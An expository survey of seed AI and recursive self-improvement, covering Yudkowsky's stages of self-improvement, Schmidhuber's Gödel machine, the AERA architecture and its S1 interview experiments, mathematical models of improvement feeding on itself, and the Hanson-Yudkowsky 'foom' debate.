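Developmental researchers may also be assuming what they ought to prove when they talk of births, infancy and teachers. Wang expected "education of AI" to become a necessary step in getting the abilities people want from a machine. One reader of his published dialogue with Muehlhauser (2012) remarked that researchers who try to reproduce the brain's algorithms find it self-evident that the resulting machine will start like a human child. This is not self-evident for a machine of any other design. Children have a long infancy partly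 because each has to learn everything separately, whereas a machine can start with a copy of another machine's knowledge.

Weng and colleagues offered biological evidence from an experiment in which scientists connected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the pathway that normally serves hearing. The hearing area of the cortex gradually took on the organisation of a visual area, and the animals learned to perform visual tasks with it. Weng's group concluded that the same developmental principles work for both senses, which suggests that one program could produce several abilities in a robot. But evolution had already prepared the ferrets' cortex for learning, so the experiment shows that development can be flexible in an animal, not that a machine has to develop its abilities gradually.

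None of the three main authors relied entirely on the analogy. Weng denied that development means starting from a blank slate, and thought inborn behaviour could help greatly at first. Thórisson said he put engineering goals first and did not require his systems to work as the brain seems to. Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and argued that an AI's growth need not follow the course by which human intelligence evolved. The argument requires only that a machine's later learning depend on its earlier development, so it can do without the comparison to childhood.

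### A mind that helps to build itself

Yudkowsky expected the programmers to do most of the early work, so he divided the handover to the AI into four stages, which he called epochs.

| Stage | What the AI contributes | What drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adjustments no better than those of an ordinary optimising compiler | The programmers alone |
| 2 | Improvements to a handful of components that it understands | The programmers, whose major improvements very occasionally enable the AI to make another |
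| 3 | A significant share of the work, perhaps including work that keeps the AI running | Almost entirely the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | Roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers make | Both, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

At the second stage, the AI's work on itself is useful mainly as a measure of its progress, because it does not noticeably speed up the project. Yudkowsky left out the obvious next stages, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers, explaining that researchers in the field generally treated that subject as taboo.

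He kept a separate scale for how far one improvement leads to another. At its lowest point, the AI applies a few rigid routines and runs out of things to improve. Next, it searches for improvements, but each further step it looks ahead multiplies the computing required, by ten if there are ten possible changes at every step. Later, the AI can always find minor improvements, but only the programmers can raise its intelligence enough to reveal new kinds. At the top of the scale, the AI's own improvements sometimes raise its intelligence that much.

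Separate scales allow for an AI that does much of the work without setting off a chain of further gains. It might, for example, do all the routine coding on a project while people still came up with every new idea. Its share of the code would measure the size of its contribution, but not whether that contribution made it better at having ideas.

This arrangement conflicts with Weng's. He required a "closed skull", meaning that the teacher may use only the robot's sensors and effectors, and may not take out a part of its brain, train it separately and put it back. He thought that a human who did this became the real controller and left the machine with fixed representations that were bound to be brittle. Yudkowsky's programmers work directly on the AI's internals from the beginning. But even Yudkowsky thought it unhealthy for people to have a permanent role in forming an AI's individual concepts.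 The AI's own deliberate thought could help form them once it was good enough.

The claim that the system starts out weak is the easiest step of the argument to challenge, because it depends on how the designers begin. A model that has learned programming from a huge amount of human code may be a capable programmer before it examines the code that runs it. It would then start well above the first stage of Yudkowsky's scale. A seed AI as he described it is weak at first by definition, but other machines that might improve themselves need not be.

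The rest of the argument does not depend on this step. The machine's history is a record of its own experience and teaching. If the machine needs help, that history must also include what its programmers did to it and when.

### Seed, rules and history

The conclusion can be written compactly. Let *S*₀ be the seed, meaning the program and knowledge with which the machine starts. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the events of its life, including lessons and any changes its programmers make. Let *U* be the rules that determine how an event changes it. Then

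*S*ₜ = *U*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

In a seed AI, *S* includes much of the learning procedure itself, and *U* is only the part that can never change. The designers know *S*₀ and *U* when they switch the machine on, but they cannot work out what the machine will be like a year later because they do not know the future events that will shape it.

The designers of a developing system have to give it a seed that meets Thórisson's condition of referring to things the machine can observe from the start. They have to set rules for which changes the machine may make and how it judges them. They also need a teaching plan and a reliable record of the machine's history. A feature list like one for a tax program would be out of date almost immediately.

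The philosophy blog Conscious Entities raised the best objection in a discussion of Thórisson's 2009 paper. A self-constructing system that became generally intelligent would be a particular arrangement of code and data, which somebody could in principle have written by hand. The blogger considered whether some minds might have to be grown, because their parts must settle into a balance that nobody can set up directly, but saw no particular reason to believe it. On this view, the system would need to grow only because the result is too complicated to write by hand in practice.

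The objection is right about the machine at any one moment. A complete copy of *S*ₜ, together with *U*, determines what the machine will do next, regardless of its history. Weng himself expected that people could move a robot's learned "brain" into a new body when the old one wore out, so owners might raise one machine and copy it a thousand times.

But a copy reproduces the machine without showing how to make a better one or why this one avoids the kitchen. It also becomes outdated when the machine learns more, and a thousand copies in different towns would soon differ from one another. "Best specified" should therefore mean only that a grown system's history is needed to explain it and to grow another with changes, though not to run it.

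### Development, learning and new versions

Development is a kind of learning that adds structure on which later learning depends, such as a new representation or a better way of practising. A machine can also learn without developing. A spam filter that adjusts its estimates of suspicious words, for example, learns within a structure that its makers chose. The distinction is not sharp. Thórisson and colleagues drew a stricter one for self-programming, which excluded most machine learning because it only adjusts parts of an existing program. They also excluded C4.5, a program that builds rules for sorting cases from examples, because although it produces something that runs, it cannot adapt to inputs outside the limits that its programmers set.

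New versions of a product also build on old ones, so building on earlier structure is not enough to make a system developmental. The changes must come from the system's own experience or be made with the help of its own intelligence. Engineers decide what changes in a phone update, and every phone of that model gets the same changes however its owner has used it. By this test, the first stage of Yudkowsky's scale is little more than a series of new versions, and the process becomes more developmental as the AI contributes more.

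One commenter on Conscious Entities suspected that a general-purpose system able to reprogram itself, if anyone could build it, would cost far more than making and upgrading special-purpose ones. That is plausible when the makers can anticipate new tasks and the users can wait for new versions. It is less plausible for the systems that Nivel and Thórisson's *Self-Programming* discusses, which must adapt efficiently to situations nobody foresaw. The paper defines autonomy itself as a process of self-programming.

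### In what sense a seed AI evolves

People often say that a seed AI would evolve. LessWrong's wiki entry used the word to describe how it would reach human-level reasoning over many iterations. In everyday English, "evolve" means to change gradually, but in biology it suggests a process with no designer and no foresight. When Rob Harris wrote in 1999 that seed AI was "analogous with the evolution of life itself", Yudkowsky disagreed. He did not argue against the analogy in detail, but pointed to his definition, in which the AI redesigns itself.

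He made the argument in his 2002 essay, which described evolution as the extreme case of design and testing "where intelligence equals zero". Mutations happen blindly at the lowest level of the genetic code, and selection can test only whole organisms. An intelligent designer, by contrast, can test a single component, predict what a change will do, and make several changes at once because they will work together.

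The last ability makes a large difference when two changes are useful together but harmful apart. If each arises independently in one birth in a million, both will arise together in about one birth in a trillion. A designer who understands why they work together can make both at once.

Biological evolution also happens to populations over generations, while development happens to an individual. Weng and colleagues distinguished their approach from "genetic search", in which researchers breed successive generations of robots, mostly in simulation, and keep the fittest. The distinction is less clear for a seed AI that improves itself by writing a successor and shutting down. It would produce a line of descent, but each member would have designed the next, so the process would still differ from evolution in the way Yudkowsky thought important.

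However, an AI with very little intelligence cannot design its successor, and Yudkowsky's own 2001 plan began with unintelligent self-modification like Eurisko's. Harris's comparison fits that first stage fairly well, but it stops fitting as the AI learns to choose changes by predicting their effects.

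## Programs designed to grow from a small seed

A program that changes itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to accept. Eurisko relied on scores, which its credit-stealing heuristic corrupted. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept a change only after proving that it was worth making. Thirteen years later, he and two colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, a program that makes many small changes without proof and keeps the ones that work. All three had already helped to build AERA, which worked in roughly this way and learned to conduct an interview by watching people do so.

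### Change only with a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a machine that starts with two programs. One does the machine's ordinary work, such as steering a robot, and can use any existing learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for better software to replace what the machine is running. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves. Similarly, the machine's proofs are about the machine itself.

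The machine tries to collect as much reward as possible in the rest of its life. If *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step, its utility at step *t* is

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where E stands for the expected value. Searching for proofs takes steps that the machine could have spent earning rewards, so the cost of the search counts too.

To prove anything about *u*, the searcher needs axioms, which are statements it can take for granted. The designers supply six kinds:

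- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of inputs that count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Axioms of arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols let the machine calculate.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at the start, including the whole starting program.
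- Utility axioms define *u*.

A program can print its own text, so it can contain a full description of itself, even if that seems circular.

The searcher finds proofs by running short programs called proof techniques, since a short program can write a long proof. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and none of them can insert an incorrect theorem. One turns the current contents of the machine's memory into a theorem, so the machine can sometimes determine what a program does by running it. The searcher gives each technique time in proportion to its probability, as Schmidhuber's 2002 problem solver did. In round *i*, a technique with probability *P* gets up to 2ⁱ*P* steps, if that is at least one. If *P* is one in eight, the technique gets up to one step in the third round and up to 128 in the tenth.

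A proof technique can also write a replacement for the machine's software. The machine will switch to it at a time *t*₁ only if it has proved that

*u*(switching at *t*₁) > *u*(not switching at *t*₁).

It then checks that there is still time before *t*₁, waits, and hands over control. The new program can rewrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

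Suppose the machine finds a way to double the speed of a routine in its proof searcher. The change takes a thousand steps, and the machine has a trillion left. It only has to prove whether making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly. Schmidhuber says a case like this may be easy. But a machine that doesn't make the change will go on searching, and the utility of not making it includes whatever the machine might find. If it were about to find a way to triple the speed, and doubling it first would interfere, it could not prove that doubling was better.

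Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly from this. If the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes has a higher utility, under the given utility function, than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof also covers the effects of a change on all later changes, so the machine does not need a separate improver for each level. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever make a change. And if the environment axioms are consistent but wrong, a change with a valid proof can still turn out badly.

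Gödel's work also implies a limit on the machine. Any consistent set of axioms of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited time the machine would have to ignore some useful changes. In some specially constructed environments, it could never prove that any change was useful. Schmidhuber answered that if there is no proof of a change's usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people often try out improvements and adopt them without proof.

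In practice, search time is a bigger problem. If a technique with probability *P* finds a useful proof in *f* steps, Schmidhuber guarantees that the search takes at most about *f*/*P* steps. A technique with 30 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The guarantee then allows up to 10³⁰ steps of searching for every step of the technique, which would take about thirty trillion years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber treats 1/*P* as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. Designers could shorten the search with stronger axioms or better starting techniques, but they would then be doing much of the machine's work themselves.

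*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which Schmidhuber co-authored, made much the same criticism. It added that he had not explained how to design a starting program and utility function general enough for realistic tasks. Nobody had built a complete Gödel machine by then, although Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a colleague at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA, had suggested some steps towards one.

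### Change first and judge by results

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, proposed an alternative, which they called experience-based AI. They objected that a proof depends on its assumptions, and that any assumptions about the real world will be inaccurate and incomplete. Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded the work, that designers cannot foresee the environments a machine will encounter.

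The three went too far in calling such proofs worthless. A proof that two sorting routines always give the same output doesn't depend on anything outside the computer. The three also accepted that formal verification might suit parts of their own kind of system. The difficulty is in choosing axioms about the environment. The assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution is probably true, but too weak to support many useful proofs. Stronger axioms make useful proofs easier to find but are more likely to be false.

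Another objection is that a program has trouble justifying its trust in a successor that reasons from the same axioms. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. Researchers were looking for ways around this problem. The three also pointed out that a machine might perfectly optimise itself for a flawed utility function.

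An experience-based system stores its knowledge and skills in small pieces called granules, which it can use to predict events and to choose subgoals. It changes itself by adding and deleting granules. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, a talk with the same title as the 2013 report, Steunebrink (2017) said that these changes must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

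Nivel and colleagues had illustrated all five with an example from AERA. The program's goal is to reach Reykjavik University, and it starts with a model that any bus will take it there. It observes two successful trips, both on yellow number 19 buses but with different licence plates. After the first, it stores a condition that the model applies only if the bus is yellow, has the number 19 and carries that exact plate. After the second, it adds a more general condition that accepts any plate.

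The new condition is fine-grained because it affects only when one model applies. It is additive because the conditions for particular plates stay in memory and compete with it. It is also tentative, since it has only two trips to support it. AERA calculates reliability as

correct predictions / (all predictions + 1),

so the condition scores 2/3 although it has never failed. After 90 correct predictions out of 90, it would score 0.99.

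AERA keeps updating this rating. When two more yellow buses, numbers 14 and 15, go somewhere else, the condition's score falls to 2/5. This is a little too low, because neither bus was a number 19. If the next six trips are on the 19 and all succeed, the score rises to 8/11. The conditions for particular plates are rarely useful, and AERA eventually discards them.

Now suppose the bus company changes the 19's route. The condition's score starts to fall, and below a certain threshold AERA phases it out. The condition still makes predictions, but the rest of the program ignores them. If they start coming true again, AERA brings the condition back. If the score instead falls below a second, lower threshold, AERA deletes the condition. Under the basic formula, a model with 1,000 successes would need 1,000 failures to fall below one half. AERA avoids this by also calculating a temporary score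 as if every model had the same fixed number of trials.

AERA reverts a change by deleting what has failed and building new candidates from recent experience, which does not restore everything that came before the change. Schmidhuber's 1994 system instead restored settings it had saved.

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* adds a precaution for new granules, which are at first allowed to make predictions but not to set subgoals. In the bus example, the program would spend a while watching where the number 19 went before boarding it.

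Dropping proof means giving up any assurance about the future. Steunebrink described the result as a "backward-looking 'proof'", because the evidence for a change comes only after the system has made it. A change that causes a disaster once in a thousand uses has about a 90% chance of getting through its first hundred without one. AERA's reliability formula also gives every failed prediction the same weight, whether it leads to a missed bus or a crash. As another safeguard, the system simulates the effects of a subgoal and checks them against its constraints before committing to it, but the simulation relies on the same models that might be wrong.

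Nivel and colleagues also accepted that their system would keep the best changes available to it, which might not be the best possible. A Gödel machine could replace its entire program in one step if it found a proof that the change was worthwhile. An experience-based system has to improve through small additions, and might never reach a design that works only when complete. However, it can add several granules together as one explanation, which helps when the pieces are useless separately.

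The 2016 paper argues that such a system would be capable of recursive self-improvement. It assumes that the world has regularities to exploit and is not too deceptive, especially while a teacher is protecting the young system. The system's granules determine its behaviour, it keeps revising them, and curiosity leads it to useful new experience, so the paper concludes that it will use what it knows to make better and better changes. But the paper describes only one level of learning, in which the system adds and deletes granules. The argument makes it plausible that the system's knowledge will keep improving, but not that its procedure for revising that knowledge will.

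### How AERA works

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. The program's parts help produce further parts (autocatalytic), its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation (endogenous), and it records what it does so it can build models of itself (reflective). Nivel et al. (2014) called their paper on it *Bounded Seed-AGI*. Its growth is "bounded" because the designers set its mission and prevent it from rewriting certain parts, and because its knowledge and computing power are limited.

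The seed contains a few drives, which are top-level goals or constraints. AERA cannot directly observe whether it has met a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so the designers also write models that link each drive to something observable, such as a reward from its owner. For a particular body and setting, they add basic commands, models of what those commands do, and categories for the program's observations. A fixed program called the executive runs all this and contains the procedures for creating and rating models.

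Like the models that Thórisson and Talbot later described, AERA's models run forwards to make predictions and backwards to find subgoals. AERA looks for new models only when a prediction fails or it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It goes back through recent observations, ignores those that its existing models respond to, and tries to link each of the others to the unexpected outcome. Suppose its goal is for a lamp to be on. A dog barks, someone touches a switch, and then the lamp lights up. AERA may build one model in which the bark turns on the lamp and another in which the touch does.

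It then replaces particular values with variables, so that a model can apply to other lamps, and looks for simple linear relations between them. For example, it might find that an object's new position is its old position plus its speed times the elapsed time.

AERA's main rule of thumb is that earlier events cause later ones. This is often wrong, but AERA relies on its ratings to remove bad models. A model that treats the dog as a cause will soon get a low rating. A model in which the rooster's crow causes the sunrise would keep a high rating until AERA acted on it, because the crow regularly comes first.

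Whenever a model makes a prediction, the executive records the event as a new observation. AERA can therefore learn models of when its own models succeed, such as the conditions in the bus example.

AERA has to work in real time and usually cannot process everything it observes. It divides its work into small jobs, each applying one program, usually a model, to one input, and does the highest-priority jobs first. For a job that makes a prediction,

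priority = usefulness of the model × urgency of the input × likelihood of the input.

AERA calculates a job's priority by multiplying the usefulness of the model, the urgency of the job and the likelihood of the input. A model is useful if it has produced valuable goals that AERA has not yet achieved. Urgency increases as a deadline approaches. If the input is a prediction from other models, its likelihood is the product of their reliabilities. For example, a chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, gives a likelihood of 0.73. If the urgency is 0.8 and the usefulness is 0.5, the job's priority is 0.29. AERA can keep postponing a job with low priority, and may cancel it once its deadline has passed.

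AERA divides its time between learning and its other work. It gives learning priority when a kind of prediction that used to succeed begins to fail, or when a kind of goal begins to succeed for reasons it cannot explain. It is also more likely to save observations for learning if they are already relevant to useful models, so what it knows affects what it learns next.

### Learning to conduct an interview

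Nivel and colleagues tested a version of AERA called S1 on conversations that combined speech, gestures and precise timing. Two people talked through a simulated video conference in which each saw the other as an animated figure. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, a speech recogniser supplied their words, and another program detected pauses and changes in pitch. S1 observed this in real time and later took over either person's role.

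| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Give or follow instructions to move objects | Ask or answer questions about recycling |
| Objects | Three cubes and two spheres, coloured red or blue | A can, two bottles, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube |
| Language | Simple sentences built from a fixed set of fragments | 100 words in more varied sentences |
| Time spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
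| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

The seed for both experiments included commands to move a hand, grab, release and point, and models of their effects. It had categories for object type and colour, a person's role, and speech. One of its top-level goals was to please the interviewer, and S1 counted this as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question. For the second experiment, the researchers added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. They did not supply a grammar or a list of permitted sentences, but they limited the speech recogniser to 100 words because it often reported words nobody had said.

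In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could move an object by grabbing it and moving its hand, or by asking the other person to move it. S1 interpreted the word "it" as the object most relevant to its current goals, usually the one someone had just been told to pick up. In the second experiment, it learned to put words in the right order, match answers to questions, point at the right moment and wait for its turn.

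S1's most impressive result was interrupting an interview to keep it within a time limit. It had seen an interviewer do this when an interview was about to run over. When S1 was the interviewer, the person answering deliberately took longer over the first questions than anyone S1 had observed. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted, which it could not have done by replaying a fixed sequence.

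The researchers watched the videos and found no errors by S1. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method for finding events that recur in the same order with similar timing. A pattern of 49 events appeared both in conversations between people and in those with S1 in either role, and it covered 77% of the combined recordings. Conversations between people contained somewhat more complex patterns, and S1 seemed to take turns slightly more slowly.

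They concluded that the results showed "without doubt" that S1 had mastered the communication methods it had observed, but the evidence is weaker than that. In the first experiment, S1 observed two of its developers, who were trying to avoid mistakes. In the second, it learned from two people and was then tested with one of them. The project's website, OpenAERA, calls the pair in one of the recycling interviews Kris and Eric, presumably Thórisson and Nivel, who would both have known what S1 was supposed to learn. S1 might have done worse with strangers, who would phrase things differently and make mistakes.

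The pattern analysis measures the timing and order of events, not understanding. A program can learn when to say that glass is made from melted minerals without having a model of melting. S1 clearly learned how this kind of interview works, but the experiment provides much less evidence about whether it knew anything about recycling.

### How open, and how deep?

S1's domain was not very open. S1 learned sentence structures and rules of conversation that nobody had written for it, from people who were not following a script. But the designers knew it would take part in conversations about objects on a table, and they chose its commands, categories, rewards and vocabulary accordingly. Nivel and colleagues argued that AERA's way of representing knowledge does not depend on the domain, so S1 and its successors could handle a vast number of tasks. This is a reasonable hope for the architecture,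 but the two experiments used versions of one kind of task. Giving S1 an unrelated task without adding anything to its seed would be a better test.

Most of what changed in S1 was its knowledge. It acquired models, conditions for using them, and combinations of observations that it could treat as a unit. These influenced which observations it saved for learning, so what it learned affected its later learning to some extent. But it could not change the procedure for building models, the kinds of linear relation it could look for, or the formulas for ratings and priorities.

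AERA could also monitor how well it was keeping up with its work, and it had commands for changing the thresholds at which it phased out and deleted models. A version that learned to use these commands well would be improving part of its acquisition machinery. The researchers did not use this ability in S1, so S1 was mostly a weak self-improver.

The experiments also don't show whether S1 became a faster learner. The second experiment took almost 500 times as much observation as the first, but its task was much harder. The researchers could have compared an experienced S1 with a fresh copy on a new kind of interview. If the experienced one needed less time, they would still have had to determine whether it had better learning methods or just more relevant knowledge.

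S1 also had no curiosity, as Nivel and colleagues acknowledged. It learned only from unexpected observations. It could not plan experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge, and it could not easily discover hidden causes. The researchers had tried starting the learning with exploratory movements, but they left this out of S1 because they had to write the necessary goals by hand and insert them at particular times. The 2016 argument for recursive self-improvement relies on curiosity, so S1 does not test that argument.

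Some of AERA's developers later worked on another design, described in *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022). The paper defines general intelligence as "work on command" and rejects both the idea that large language models would soon lead to artificial general intelligence and the claim that general intelligence cannot exist. AERA still appears in surveys of the field. Bennett (2025) compares it with other architectures, including Pei Wang's NARS and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but this is an overview of designs, not a new experiment.

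Schmidhuber returned to the Gödel machine in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote. It describes self-editing programming agents as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. Like the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, the system evaluates changes by how well the resulting agents perform on tests, not by proof. In this respect it is closer to experience-based AI than to the original Gödel machine.

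## Whether self-improvement keeps feeding itself

Nobody has shown that AERA's improvements led to further improvements, and Eurisko's eventually ran out. In his 2002 essay, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where an AI on one rung has to find enough new improvements to reach the next. He also compared improvements to dominoes, because one may lead to no others, a few or a whole series, so a small cause can have a very large effect. He admitted that nobody knew how capable an AI would have to be to keep improving without its programmers, or how fast it would then improve.

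### Counting the dominoes

Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to *r* more of the same size. One improvement by the programmers leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| *r* | Total improvements, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
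| 0.99 | 100 |

An AI with an *r* of 0.9 would make nine out of every ten improvements to itself, yet it would soon stop improving if its programmers stopped working on it. It is also hard to tell from an AI's early progress whether it could keep improving without them. After ten rounds, an *r* of 0.99 gives a total of 9.6 and an *r* of 1.01 gives 10.5, although the first total will level off at 100 and the second will grow forever.

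There is no reason for *r* to stay constant. It will tend to fall if the AI finds the easiest improvements first. In Yampolskiy's example of a compiler that optimises itself, the second gain was only about 0.15 times the first. Even if *r* starts above 1, the improvements can eventually shrink. If *r* is 1.5 in the first round and drops by 0.1 each round, the improvements grow to 3.6 times the size of the first and then shrink, for a total of about 27 times the first.

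Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a reason why *r* might rise instead. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1% is a bad investment for a $10 million company but a good one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better algorithm is worth more to an AI that runs on more hardware. Adding hardware could therefore raise *r* from below 1 to above 1, though he saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was.

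The value of *r* also leaves out how long each round takes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the atomic pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 more. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

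An AI that improves itself by rewriting its software can use its gains sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Frequent small gains can beat rare large ones. An investment that gains 0.1% an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year.

### Growth that depends on ability

The same problem has a continuous version. Let *A* be the system's ability, and let its rate of growth be proportional to a power of *A*:

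d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵖ.

The constant *c* sets the initial speed, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly ability feeds back into growth. If *p* is 0, ability doesn't affect growth, which stays steady. The table gives the results for a system that starts with an ability of 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

| *p* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
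| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

With an exponent below 1, ability still grows without limit, unlike the total in the domino model when *r* is below 1. Exponential growth can also be slow. Yudkowsky mentions an estimate that American productivity growth had dropped to 0.25% a year. At that rate, productivity would take 277 years to double.

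With an exponent above 1, the equation gives infinite ability at a definite date. No physical machine can have infinite ability, so the equation must fail before then. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) discuss a model with an exponent of 2 that fits parts of biological and human history. They point out that it describes how a system of many agents grows. If it applied to AI, a population of AIs would eventually outgrow any single AI growing exponentially.

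Yudkowsky's best-known illustration also has an exponent of 2 and resembles his thought experiment about Intel. If researchers who double the speed of computers every 18 months ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He posed this puzzle to people when he was seventeen, but by 2013 he no longer thought that faster chips would matter much, because he expected better algorithms to matter more. He still took the calculation as a hint that research should speed up considerably if researchers could use its results to think faster.

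The exponent depends on how we measure ability. In computer chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's rating. If computing power grows exponentially, the rating rises in a straight line, so the same progress has an exponent of 1 when measured by computing power and 0 when measured by rating. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so claiming that AI progress will be exponential means little without specifying what quantity will grow.

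### Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to improve a set of tools by using them on one another. It would keep the results secret until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

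The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a famous public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson thought that a look at modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small group of AIs, or a single one, could do without those insights.

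Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was how quickly a system's output became part of the system, which he called "recursivity". He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could change the system doing the inventing. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any better than human teams with tools.

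Engelbart's failure is good evidence that foresight and useful tools are not enough. It is weaker evidence about seed AI, because his team's self-improvement was of the weak kind. But Yudkowsky had no example of a machine that improved its own intelligence and kept going. Hanson's argument would also apply to such a machine if better minds, like better tools, come from thousands of small insights. A lone AI would then have a low *r* even though it could rewrite every part of itself. The disagreement depends largely on whether a few deep changes can make a mind much better, and the debate produced no direct evidence on that.

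Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one project could leave the rest behind. Suppose that an improvement by one project leads to an average of 1.2 more across the field, but only 0.1 more in the same project. The field can then grow without limit, although no project could do so alone. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread widely because information about them leaked. Yudkowsky later made a similar point about China, which was growing faster than Australia partly because it could easily import existing knowledge. By contrast, he said, the ancestors of humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species. AI projects would be more like countries if they could easily use one another's discoveries, and more like species if their designs were secret or incompatible.

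Hanson preferred to forecast from past changes. He counted four great accelerations, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that after the next one the economy would take between a week and a month to double. Yudkowsky objected that other people could choose different comparisons and get different answers. He also argued that all recorded economic growth had come from brains of essentially the same design, so its pattern might not hold once minds could redesign themselves. Hanson had the better data, though none of it covered such minds. Yudkowsky conceded that his own theory, which did cover them, made only vague, qualitative predictions.

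### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the problem in economic terms. An AI can invest its mental work in more hardware, faster thinking or better algorithms, and each lets it do more mental work, which it can invest again. He called the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and described three possible outcomes.

In a "fizzle", returns are so poor that improvement soon stops. If the return on work equals its base-10 logarithm, 1,000 units of work give the AI back 3 units, and adding those to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 3.0013. In a "combustion", AIs gradually do more of the world's work and the whole economy grows faster, roughly as Hanson expected. In an "explosion", a single AI gets large returns quickly enough to pull far ahead. Yudkowsky expected an explosion. He thought a self-improving AI would either get stuck without outside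 help or break through, with only a narrow range of abilities between the two.

His main evidence was human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, to save energy. They grew instead, so additional brain tissue must still have been worth the energy it used. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to produce each successive improvement.

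This is evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in effort, but it is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Part of the human advantage came from language, which let people build on one another's knowledge, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky, who considered this objection at length, replied that people might be only slightly past the threshold, because they cannot copy skills directly from one mind to another as AIs might. That is possible, but we can't tell from the evolutionary record whether it is true.

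He also compared two chess programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, was rated about 2,700, while the later Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 on a computer with about a fifth of the processing power listed for Deep Blue. The comparison overstates the gain from software, because the figure for Deep Blue leaves out hundreds of chips built specially for chess. Better algorithms clearly helped, but people wrote them, so the comparison can't be used to estimate *r* for a program that improves itself. Yudkowsky did not claim that one growth law fitted all his evidence. The next section covers measurements at AI companies, which address the question more directly.

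### Are there limits in principle?

Yampolskiy collected arguments that self-improvement must stop or cannot happen at all. Physics limits how much any machine can compute, though he thought present machines were probably very far from that limit. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement. A program that already plays checkers perfectly cannot get better at it, and no procedure can solve certain problems, however intelligent the machine running it.

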